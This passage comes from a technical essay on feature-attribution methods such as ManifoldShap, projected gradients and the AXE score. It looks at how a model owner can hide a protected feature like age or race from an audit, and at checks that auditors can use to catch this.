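The *do* means setting those features directly without adjusting the others. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $Z$, their team values also differ by at most $\delta$, however much the models differ outside $Z$. Blöbaum and Minorics had co-written the 2019 argument for marginal values, so this is a partial concession from supporters of that approach.

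The researchers tested ManifoldShap on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a true model that uses only $x_1$. The feature $x_2$ ranked above $x_1$ for more than 30% of data points with conditional values, 4% with ManifoldShap and none with marginal values. The researchers then added $5x_2$ to the model outside a region meant to hold 99.9% of the data. This raised the share to more than half with marginal values and about 10% with ManifoldShap. The change shouldn't have affected ManifoldShap if the region were exact, so the increase probably comes from estimating the region.

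Taufiq and colleagues also repeated the attack by Slack and colleagues on COMPAS, using decoy features that were correlated with race. Marginal and conditional values both ranked a decoy first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked a decoy first. But the defense used the same estimate of the realistic region that the attack had used to decide when to switch rules. A real auditor wouldn't have the attacker's detector, and any mismatch between the auditor's estimate of the region and the attacker's would give the attacker some opportunity to manipulate the explanation.

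### Two features that are always equal

The compromise fails when few combinations of feature values are realistic. In the duplicated-feature example, the only realistic inputs are $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. If we set $x_2$ to 1 and discard unrealistic combinations, $x_1$ must also be 1, so ManifoldShap gives the conditional answer of 0.25 for each feature.

Projection has the same difficulty. Suppose a bank records each applicant's age, which is a protected feature, and years lived in the country. All its past applicants are lifelong residents, so the two numbers are always equal. Model A uses only age and has the gradient $(1, 0)$, while Model B uses only years of residence and has the gradient $(0, 1)$. Both gradients project to $(0.5, 0.5)$.

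No test that uses only outputs on the data can distinguish the two models, because their outputs there are identical.

This is accurate in one respect, because every past applicant gets the same score from both models, so replacing A with B would not help older people. An explanation of B that gave age a score of zero would suggest that the change helps them. Taufiq and colleagues defend crediting an unused feature on similar grounds. A function that equals the model inside the realistic region and zero outside it matches the model on all realistic inputs, yet it can depend on a feature the model doesn't use. This shows that the data don't require a score of zero for the feature, but not which other score is right.

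The split into two halves is harder to defend because it suggests that the model uses both features equally, and neither A nor B does. The data determine only the sum of the two gradient components, since the score rises by 1 when age and residence both rise by a year. Any gradient $(0.5+t,\; 0.5-t)$ gives the same rise, so the accurate report is a single value of 1 for the pair.

As with income and taxes, the split also depends on the units. If the bank records residence in months, the data direction becomes $(1, 12)$ and model A's gradient projects to

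$$\left(\tfrac{1}{145},\; \tfrac{12}{145}\right).$$

After we multiply by the input, age gets $1/145$ of the credit, or 0.7%. The model still uses only age, and the projection is exact. The bank has hidden the protected feature by changing a column from years to months.

Conditional Shapley values don't have this problem, because months and years of residence carry the same information about age. But they divide credit equally among copies, so listing nine copies of residence would cut age's share to a tenth. A mild version of this occurred with real data in the mortality model, where adding body mass index to the explanation lowered the other features' scores. Giving one score to each group of features that the data can't separate would prevent both problems when the features are exact copies.

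The projected gradient's failure to distinguish the two models becomes a defect once the data change. Suppose a 50-year-old who arrived in the country five years ago applies for a loan. Model A's score is 50 and model B's is 5, but the projected gradient predicts 27.5 for both. If the law forbids the bank to use age as an input, the projected gradient also fails to show that only model A breaks that law.

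### Checks that serve both aims

An auditor can give both sides the information they want by reporting the tangent and normal parts of the gradient separately. Model A's gradient is $(0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, -0.5)$, and model B's is $(0.5, 0.5) + (-0.5, 0.5)$. The normal part describes what would happen if age and residence stopped varying together. If nobody has manipulated the gradient, the sign of the normal part shows which of the two the model uses. Because an owner can fake the normal part, the auditor should treat it as a prediction to test.

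The test is to move inputs slightly off the data and compare the change in score with what the gradient predicts. Raising age by a year with residence fixed moves A's score by 1 and B's by 0. For the ripple, a normal step of 0.1 should move the score by 1 according to the gradient, but it moves the score by at most 0.01, so the large gradient has almost no effect on the model's behavior. The changes should be about as large as real errors, such as camera noise or typing mistakes. Larger changes are less informative about ordinary use, and they make it easier for a model to detect the test and switch to an innocuous rule.

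A model can pass this test and still have a misleading explanation. With a multiplier of 64, the discriminatory bank's score responds to a small tax error just as its gradient predicts, but gender makes up less than 1% of the explanation.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a score called AXE that could catch this case without any off-data predictions. It works on tables of features, and asks whether the features an explanation ranks highest are enough to predict the model's output:

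1. For each record, take the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores in its explanation.
2. Find the $k$ other records closest to it on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output for the record from its outputs for those neighbors.
4. Report how often this prediction is right.

The bank's manipulated gradient ranks taxes highest. Applicants who paid similar taxes include both men and women, and the bank lends only to the men. If the sexes are equally represented, these neighbors predict the decision correctly about half the time. An explanation that ranks gender highest would score 1.

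Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on ten models built with the attack by Slack and colleagues, using data about credit, defendants and crime rates. They compared it with two existing scores, PGI and PGU, which are based on how much a model's output changes when features are altered. PGI alters the features an explanation ranks as important, and is better when the output changes more. PGU alters the unimportant features, and is better when the output changes less. A score failed on a model if it didn't rate the explanation naming the protected feature above every explanation naming a decoy. PGI failed on three models, PGU on seven and AXE on none. Under AXE, explanations that named the protected feature scored between 0.955 and 1, and those that named a decoy scored between 0.68 and 0.77.

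This was an easy test for AXE. The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each with a single important feature. On real records the models relied only on the protected feature, so neighbors that match on it will almost always get the same prediction. The high scores for decoys also show that an AXE score means little without something to compare it with. Scores for individual records are coarse. In the paper's diabetes example, four explanations of one prediction scored 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, which with $k = 5$ means that two, three, four and five neighbors agreed.

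AXE can't resolve the hard case either. Age and residence give the same neighbors, so an explanation naming either one gets the same score for both models. A close but imperfect proxy would score almost as well, and a bank that knew about AXE could name one. Decoys correlated with race, like those in the ManifoldShap experiment, would have made the test harder.

AXE follows the same-behavior view when it scores explanations of real records. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) consider sets of models that perform about equally well. They accept that explanations should differ for inputs off the data if the models use different features there. By that standard, A and B can share an explanation for every lifelong resident, but the explanation for the applicant who arrived five years ago should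 name age under A and residence under B.
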